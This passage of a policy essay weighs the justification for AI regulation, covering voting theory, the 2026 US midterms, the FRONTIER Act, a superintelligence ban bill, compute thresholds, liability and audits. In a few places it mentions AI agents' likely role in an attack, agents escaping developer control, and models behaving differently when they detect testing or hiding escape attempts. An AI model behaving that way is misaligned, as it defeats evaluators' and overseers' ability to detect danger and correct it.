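Condorcet's argument for majority voting gives little support to a popular vote on the probability of extinction from AI. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a version of the idea that many people are more likely to be right than one. If 10,001 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If each person has only a 49% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Few voters have studied AI alignment,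 so they may not be more likely to be right than wrong, and many get their information from the same sources, so their judgments aren't independent.

Waldron offered a better argument in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). When people disagree in good faith but need a common decision, a majority vote respects them by giving each person's opinion equal weight. The argument holds even if voters are no better than experts at assessing risks, because the decision is also about which risks they are willing to accept.

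Experts are better qualified to say what a model can do, but their knowledge does not give them a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagined replying to an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A biologist may know how much a model would help someone design a virus without knowing how many jobs or cures the public should give up to reduce the danger. Many leading AI experts also work for the companies they would be regulating.

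A sensible arrangement would let independent experts test models and publish their estimates, including their disagreements, while elected legislators decide how much risk is acceptable. Courts would protect basic liberties from both groups. Rawls's theory allows this for commercial rules. When several laws are compatible with the principles of justice, he regarded whichever one the legislature properly enacts as just. But on liberty of conscience, he denied that a majority's wishes give the state any right to act.

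### What did American voters authorise in 2026?

The elections of November 2026 left Democrats with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues think voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to address AI, though its content is unclear. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor, but accounts differ on what the issue was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe it as data centres, while Crowell & Moring say it was AI and data centres.

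Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), although trackers disagree about the exact count. In the article's own August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. People who vote against a data centre because of its noise or water use are not necessarily voting for mandatory tests of whether AI could help make biological weapons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that data centres were not voters' most important issue, though most voters thought AI did more harm than good.

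Opinion polls give better evidence about safety rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed in September thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. But people also wanted the government to promote innovation, and 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. *2026 midterms appendix additional charts* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in July, 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI. The public seems to want AI under control but not to have agreed on how to control it or which institution to trust with the job.

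Even a clear mandate from voters would not make a rule just. Popular support gives legislators authority to choose among laws that respect basic liberties, and it makes a law more likely to last, but it does not make a model more dangerous or excuse censoring what the model says about politics. The people at risk would have had the same claim not to be killed even if voters had approved of AI companies in every contest.

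### People without a vote

Most of the people an American AI model might kill are not American. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin discussed the proposal that everyone a decision may affect should have a say in it. A model that could start a pandemic may affect everyone on Earth, so the proposal would require a worldwide vote on an American safety law. No institution could hold such a vote, and foreigners could use the same argument to claim a vote on American taxes and interest rates.

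A more practical approach is to ask legislators to imagine the positions reversed. If a Chinese company planned to release a model that might start an epidemic in Ohio, Americans would want to know who had tested it and what the test had found. They can hardly deny people abroad the same information about American models. Legislators might also have to count benefits abroad, since a rule that delays an American model could deprive patients in Kenya, who have no vote either, of a drug. This approach requires legislators to treat foreign deaths as no less important than American ones, but not to give foreigners a veto.

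Future generations cannot vote. Rawls tried to include them by imagining that the people who choose the principles of justice represent continuing family lines and care about their immediate descendants. But major policies change who is born, a problem Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A woman born in 2090 under a strict AI law could not usually complain that a looser law would have been better for her, because under a looser law her parents might never have met. And if AI caused human extinction before 2090, nobody would be there to complain. A theory that counts only the complaints of particular people will therefore miss much of what is bad about extinction.

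Wales has tried to give future people a representative. Under a 2015 law, a Future Generations Commissioner reviews the decisions of public bodies and makes recommendations, but cannot veto anything. A similar official for AI would not always argue for more restrictions, since people born later could gain more than anyone from new medicines. But a two-week delay would barely affect them, whereas extinction would mean they were never born. The official would therefore have strong reasons to support careful testing and, if testing worked, equally strong reasons to oppose a permanent halt.

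## How do testing, reporting, licensing and bans each fare?

A two-week testing requirement and a permanent ban on research are very different restrictions, so an argument for one may not support the other. Courts in Germany, Canada, South Africa and many other countries judge restrictions by a four-step proportionality test. The state must have a legitimate aim. The restriction must help to achieve that aim (suitability), and there must be no less restrictive measure that would work equally well (necessity). The benefit must also justify the burden on the people who lose some freedom (balance).

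Canada's Supreme Court set out its version in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and Canadian law presumed that anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them unless they proved otherwise. The judges agreed that stopping the drug trade was an important aim. But possessing a small amount is hardly evidence of dealing, so the presumption failed the suitability test.

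American courts use other tests, such as strict scrutiny, but a legislator anywhere can go through the four steps before voting. Necessity is the hardest step to apply. A milder rule is rarely exactly as effective as a stricter one. For example, a one-week test will sometimes miss what a two-week test would catch. If any small gain in safety makes the stricter rule necessary, this step excludes almost nothing. A sensible legislator would accept slightly less safety for much more freedom, but that already involves some balancing. Supporters of the protective justification can accept the balancing step as long as it weighs liberties against other liberties.

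### The bills before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a House bill, is the most detailed American proposal. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
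| Large | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier to assess its precautions |

The bill's main sponsors, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, want a single national rulebook. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on the same subjects, and that this clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would benefit from uniform rules, but if the federal regulator became lax, no state could make up for it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the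 bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling an override of state law a "non-starter" during discussion of an earlier draft.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, goes much further. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, and a Senate draft would let officials block unsafe models.

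None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and its text was still under revision in early December. The ban bill also remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

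### Reporting incidents

A duty to report incidents has a legitimate aim and limits only a company's freedom to keep quiet. It can serve that aim only if the company notices the incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred. OpenAI took a week to discover its agents' likely role in the Hugging Face attack, so a report would have been due about ten days after the attack ended. The duty works better if companies must also monitor their agents.

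One objection to mandatory reporting is that a company would have to give the state evidence against itself. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from forcing a person to incriminate herself, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no such privilege. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the court upheld a law requiring even individual drivers to stop after an accident and leave their names. The objection has little legal force against the FRONTIER Act, which puts the duty on the developer. It still has some practical force, because an engineer whose mistake let an agent escape will be slower to tell her employer if she could go to prison for it.

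Aviation regulators have a partial solution. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives the penalty if they report promptly. An AI law could similarly promise not to punish honest mistakes that a developer reports on time. This would weaken deterrence somewhat but produce more information. The ban bill's threat of prison could discourage reporting.

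Trade secrets are a more serious concern, since a good incident report may describe how a company trains or guards its models. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticides, the Supreme Court accepted that the government could require safety data as a condition of selling a product, but said it might owe compensation if it revealed trade secrets it had promised to protect. The FRONTIER Act keeps incident reports confidential and limits access to officials who need them. Confidential reporting is less restrictive than publication and gives officials the same information, though it gives the public less chance to check their work.

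Mandatory reporting therefore passes all four steps fairly easily. A voluntary system would restrict companies less, but they would have the least reason to report their worst failures.

### Auditing precautions

An audit limits a company's control over its records and premises, and may also affect the privacy of staff and customers. The FRONTIER Act gives auditors access to all records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. Those systems may hold users' conversations, so a less intrusive law would limit auditors to security settings and anonymised samples unless they had a specific reason to see more.

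Under the bill, an auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer must also retain a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. This organization must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot tone it down first.

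Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favours this design because it uses specialists' expertise and keeps detailed technical standards out of law. Critics of private auditing have long worried that auditors will be lenient with the clients who pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave excellent ratings to many mortgage securities issued by the banks that paid them. The FRONTIER Act bars payment that depends on an auditor's findings, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year. Auditors would be more independent if the regulator chose them and charged the developer.

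Verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard writes a trade-off justification into law. Vector, the science model from earlier sections, is worth $500 million a year to its users and has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. If a verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $1 billion and Vector fails. If a test halves the risk, the loss falls to $500 million, which only equals the benefit, so Vector still fails. At $8 million a life, the tested model passes. The bill does not set the value of a life, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

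A follower of Rawls would object that, under this standard, a large enough commercial benefit could excuse a serious threat to everyone's basic liberties. Requiring adequate security first, and then weighing only the remaining risks against the benefits, would answer that objection. The bill also excludes lawful federal government activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a verifier would not have to consider some of the uses that Pettit's followers would most want checked.

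### Testing before release

A mandatory test limits the developer's freedom to trade and briefly deprives users of a new model. Whether the test is suitable depends partly on its purpose. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as published by the U.S. Congress, would create a federal testing programme for systems above 10²⁶ operations, partly to give legislators "empirical data" for later rules. Almost any honest test would provide such data, but officials could often collect it after a release, so collecting it is a poor reason to delay one. Preventing a dangerous release is a better reason, provided the test can detect the danger.

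Tests can fail to reveal that a model is dangerous. If testers get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, a more persistent criminal might still succeed. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. An official seal of approval could therefore make people less careful with a dangerous model.

These weaknesses are a stronger reason not to certify a system as safe than not to test it. Airports have good reason to use metal detectors even though the machines miss plastic explosives. The law should require tests for particular dangers and make developers fix the problems found, but it should not let them advertise a pass as proof of safety.

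Mandatory testing also delays releases. If a company releases a new model every two months and each waits two weeks for testing, its customers are using the older model almost a quarter of the time. A short-staffed agency could stretch the wait to six months. Under American law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A similar rule for AI would limit delays by letting a developer release its model when the test period ended, unless officials gave reasons to stop it. Testing during the last weeks of training would shorten the wait further.

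A milder alternative is for developers to publish their own tests. That may be enough for a model that writes business letters, such as Quill. It is less adequate where a mistake could kill thousands of strangers, because the company gains from an early launch and the strangers bear most of the loss.

### Whom a computing threshold catches

A licensing law has to specify who needs a licence, and the ban bill does so with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on systems at or above that size would pause at once and resume only when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Any company that built or sold such systems would then need a charter from the department.

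Suppose a chip for training AI performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In an hour it performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸, so the threshold corresponds to

10²⁵ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 7 million chip-hours.

A company with 10,000 such chips would reach it in 29 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups and some groups of universities could raise. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher, so reaching it with the same chips would take about 290 days and cost $140 million.

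The lower threshold covers many developers. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone has been able to download since July 2024. In the European Union, a model that crosses the same threshold becomes subject to testing and reporting duties, whereas the ban bill would require developers to stop work on any new model of that size.

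The threshold also misses some capable models. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although its developer reported results close to those of leading American models of the time.

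Better training methods can weaken the threshold, but faster chips don't. A chip five times as fast lets a company reach 10²⁵ operations with 2,000 chips instead of 10,000, but the company still crosses the threshold. Better methods let it build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a model with a dangerous ability can fall below the threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. The same rate implies that 10²⁵ operations now accomplish roughly what twelve times as many did when Llama 3.1 appeared, so old models trained with that many operations are a poor guide to what new ones can do.

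The FRONTIER Act lets its regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. A republican would welcome this limit because it prevents an agency from extending its own power to ever smaller developers. But if a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to develop and appears in models below the threshold, the regulator can do nothing until Congress acts. A compromise would let the regulator lower the threshold for a limited time, after public notice and with evidence that smaller models had a specific dangerous ability.

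### Do licences keep out newcomers?

A licence restricts economic freedom and some research, and its costs fall most heavily on newcomers. If an application costs $7 million in lawyers, tests and security, it adds 50% to the cost of a $14 million training run but less than 1% to that of a billion-dollar programme. Established companies would also know the officials and have a record to show them. A regulator could therefore end up protecting these companies without intending to.

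A register is the least restrictive alternative. The FRONTIER Act includes one and fines large developers $10,000 a day if they operate without filing. Officials cannot refuse a properly completed statement. If the state only needs to know who is training large models, a register is enough and a licence fails the necessity test. But a register is not enough if the state needs to stop a developer that cannot protect its model weights from theft.

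Licensing therefore makes most sense for developers whose models have shown a dangerous ability, or are very likely to. Regulators can use a computing threshold to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which need a licence. Requiring a licence for every model above 10²⁵ operations would burden the developers of many harmless ones. The state could reduce the harm to newcomers by paying for their first tests. But a company that cannot afford adequate security for a dangerous model has a weak claim to an exemption, just as a small airline has a weak claim to skip aircraft maintenance.

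### Orders to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model only if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because the bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A model that might help someone build a virus next year arguably presents such a risk today. The law would restrain officials better if it required them to show that the harm itself could happen before an ordinary rule or court case could prevent it.

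The bill's procedures are more protective. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, so a model could be off the market for about four and a half months before the Secretary needed a new finding to keep it off. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the developer can demand a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Each order must describe the danger and state what would end it. The Secretary can limit an order to certain users or functions. If only Vector's help with viruses is dangerous, the Secretary could suspend that and leave the rest available, as the necessity step requires.

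No other federal official could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill removes some discretion as well as adding some. But an official who cited another reason, such as espionage, might still be able to use export controls as the Commerce Department did in June.

Anthropic's draft has a narrower trigger and would require the government to get a court order. Anthropic has an interest in this, since it sells models that officials might block and lost two of them for weeks in June. But a rule can benefit a company and still be good, and a judge who hears a case before officials block a model can prevent mistakes that a later hearing could only correct. The disadvantage is that a week in court could be too long if a developer is about to publish dangerous weights. A law could instead let officials halt a release for two or three days while a judge considers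 the evidence, which would be almost as quick as the FRONTIER Act and much less open to abuse.

A narrow trigger may seem inadequate to people exposed to the risks it leaves out. If it covered only biological weapons, for example, officials might be unable to stop a model from hacking into hospitals. The effect of the Senate draft, or of any other law against "unsafe" models, depends heavily on what "unsafe" means and who has to prove it.

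### A ban on superintelligence

The ban bill would prohibit two kinds of AI. One exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The other could destroy humanity or take away its power, including by overthrowing the federal government. Preventing either disaster is clearly a legitimate aim.

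It is less clear whether an American ban would be suitable. If a company elsewhere built the same system a year later, Americans would have given up its benefits and still faced the danger. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without such an agreement. A year's delay could still be useful if researchers used it to make the system safer, and the United States would find it hard to ask other countries for restraint while its own companies rushed to build such systems.

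The definitions also create a problem at the necessity step. "Human performance" might mean the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and the first reading covers far more systems. The bill would also ban models with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to deceive humans. Almost any capable chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a literal reading would ban models that people use every day. The law would need to specify which kind of deception matters, such as hiding an escape attempt from the developer. Business Standard reports that an executive order of September 29 directed the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, which makes the vocabulary more confusing.

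The penalties affect a basic liberty, even if building the technology is not one. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide. Rawls counted the liberty of the person as basic, and a state that imprisons someone for 20 years owes her a clear statement of what she must not do. The sponsors compare the sentences to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an engineer, unlike a physicist building a bomb, may not know in advance whether her next model will be better than people at most things.

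Sanders and Casar lead the progressive wing of American politics and object to both the power of "AI oligarchs" and the danger of their products. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as a sign of how that wing will approach AI before the 2028 presidential election. The bill could damage the careers of some of its supporters. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China to end the race, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

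In September, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office defended the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, partly by pointing out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards proved inadequate. If companies break such promises, the state has a reason to make them enforceable. A law could halt a developer until it fixed a specific failure, which is much less restrictive than pausing everyone above 10²⁵ operations. The general pause is necessary only if the next generation of models would be too dangerous even when handled carefully, and for now only forecasts suggest that.

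### Could developers simply pay for the damage?

Someone who values liberty might prefer *liability*, which restricts nobody in advance but lets people sue developers who harm them. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the model best.

The law professor Steven Shavell identified its main weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns. If a precaution lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*, the disaster would cost *H*, and the company has assets of *W*, then liability gives the company a reason to spend up to

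*p* × *W*, when *W* is less than *H*.

A precaution that lowers the probability of a harm *H* by *p* is worth *p* × *H* to society. Suppose Vector's developer owns $50 billion, which is the most it can lose. An epidemic that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. A test that lowers the probability of that epidemic by 1 in 20,000 is worth $500 million to the public, but it spares the developer an expected loss of only $2.5 million. Even a company that assessed its liability accurately and honestly would skip the test if it cost $3 million.

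Gabriel Weil, another law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, courts would add *punitive damages*, a payment beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay while it still existed and had money. This works only if a smaller accident comes before the disaster. The US Supreme Court has also suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, so the punitive damages for a break-in that did $1 million of damage would usually be less than $10 million.

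*Compulsory insurance* makes more money available and gives insurers a reason to inspect their customers. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, operators of American nuclear reactors must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than their insurance covers. The insurance and the fund now provide about $16 billion together. The same amount for Vector's developer would raise the assets at stake from $50 billion to $66 billion, and its financial incentive to test from $2.5 million to $3.3 million. Insurance could work very well for fraud or ordinary cyberattacks, since insurers would soon learn which developers have the most claims, but it provides no deterrence against extinction.

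Mandatory insurance may also work like a licence. If the law forbids a company to operate without cover and no insurer will sell it any, then private firms have closed the company down, and it has nobody to appeal to. New companies without a safety record would suffer first.

### Rules on uses, companies and certifiers

Jeremy Howard and Dwarkesh Patel both preferred *rules on uses*, which forbid attacking a power station but let anyone build a model capable of attacking one. Such rules leave research and honest customers alone, and they can deter a business that wants to avoid a fine. A fine would not deter a terrorist who expects to die, because he has no assets that matter to him, so for the worst attacks these rules face an extreme form of Shavell's problem. They also would not stop a model that escaped its developer's control.

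*Company-based rules* regulate developers according to their size or spending. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan recommended this approach over thresholds for individual models. A company that spends billions on AI remains regulated when its training becomes more efficient, and the rules can cover its security, its internal use of models and its treatment of staff who report dangers. The rules exempt start-ups, even though a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

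The FRONTIER Act's tiers leave another gap, because a company counts as large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion trying to build superintelligence but sold nothing would have no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. It would still have to report incidents once it began training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Removing the revenue requirement would close this gap.

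Company-based rules can influence a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, because the state can fine it before anything happens. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused to work with a verifier would risk fines of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A company that only just qualified as very large would have average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, so it would lose more than a fifth of its revenue. A fine of that size is a much stronger reason to comply than a small chance of bankruptcy.

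*Private certification* can prevent harm in the same way if a developer needs the certificate to operate. Certifiers are even less able than developers to pay for a disaster, and few firms would take the work without some legal protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers immunity from claims over catastrophes unless they caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct, which must be proved to a high standard. But a verifier with little to fear from the courts will be careful mainly because it could lose its licence. Officials must revoke the licence if models the verifier approved prove inadequately protected and it had not warned of the problem.

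Verifiers under the bill also cannot stop a release. If one finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who decides what to do. This keeps a private firm from controlling its clients' releases, and it means certification depends on the government having the power to block a model.

The table gives the justification that fits each rule best, on the assumption that the rule is reasonably well drafted.

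| Rule | Liberties it touches | Best justification |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A company's freedom to keep quiet; possibly its staff's protection against self-incrimination | Protective for escapes and threats to life; trade-off for property damage |
| Audit against the company's own framework | Control of premises and papers; privacy of staff and users | Protective, because strangers need assurance they cannot get for themselves |
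| FRONTIER Act verification | The same, with closer supervision | Trade-off, because the verifier weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk |
| Short test for dangerous abilities | Freedom to trade; users' access for a few weeks | Protective for threats to life or self-government; trade-off for fraud |
| Licence for a model with a proven dangerous ability | Freedom to trade; some research; newcomers' chance to compete | Protective |
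| Licence for every model above 10²⁵ operations | The same, for many more people | Trade-off at most; neither where a register would do |
| Temporary order with a prompt hearing in court | Freedom to trade; users' access to a model they may rely on | Protective |
| Order under secret or vague criteria | The same, plus security from arbitrary power | Neither |
| General pause above 10²⁵ operations | Freedom to trade; research; access to future models | Trade-off, unless strong evidence shows that narrower rules would fail |
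| Ban on building superintelligence | Research and enterprise; the liberty of anyone imprisoned | Protective if the gravest forecasts are sound and milder rules would fail; otherwise neither |
| Ban on any model able to deceive people | Nearly everyone's use of AI, including for thought and speech | Neither |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Mostly property; newcomers' access if insurers refuse them | Protective for injuries a company can pay for; trade-off for money losses |
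| Rules against destructive uses | The freedom to attack or defraud others | Protective |
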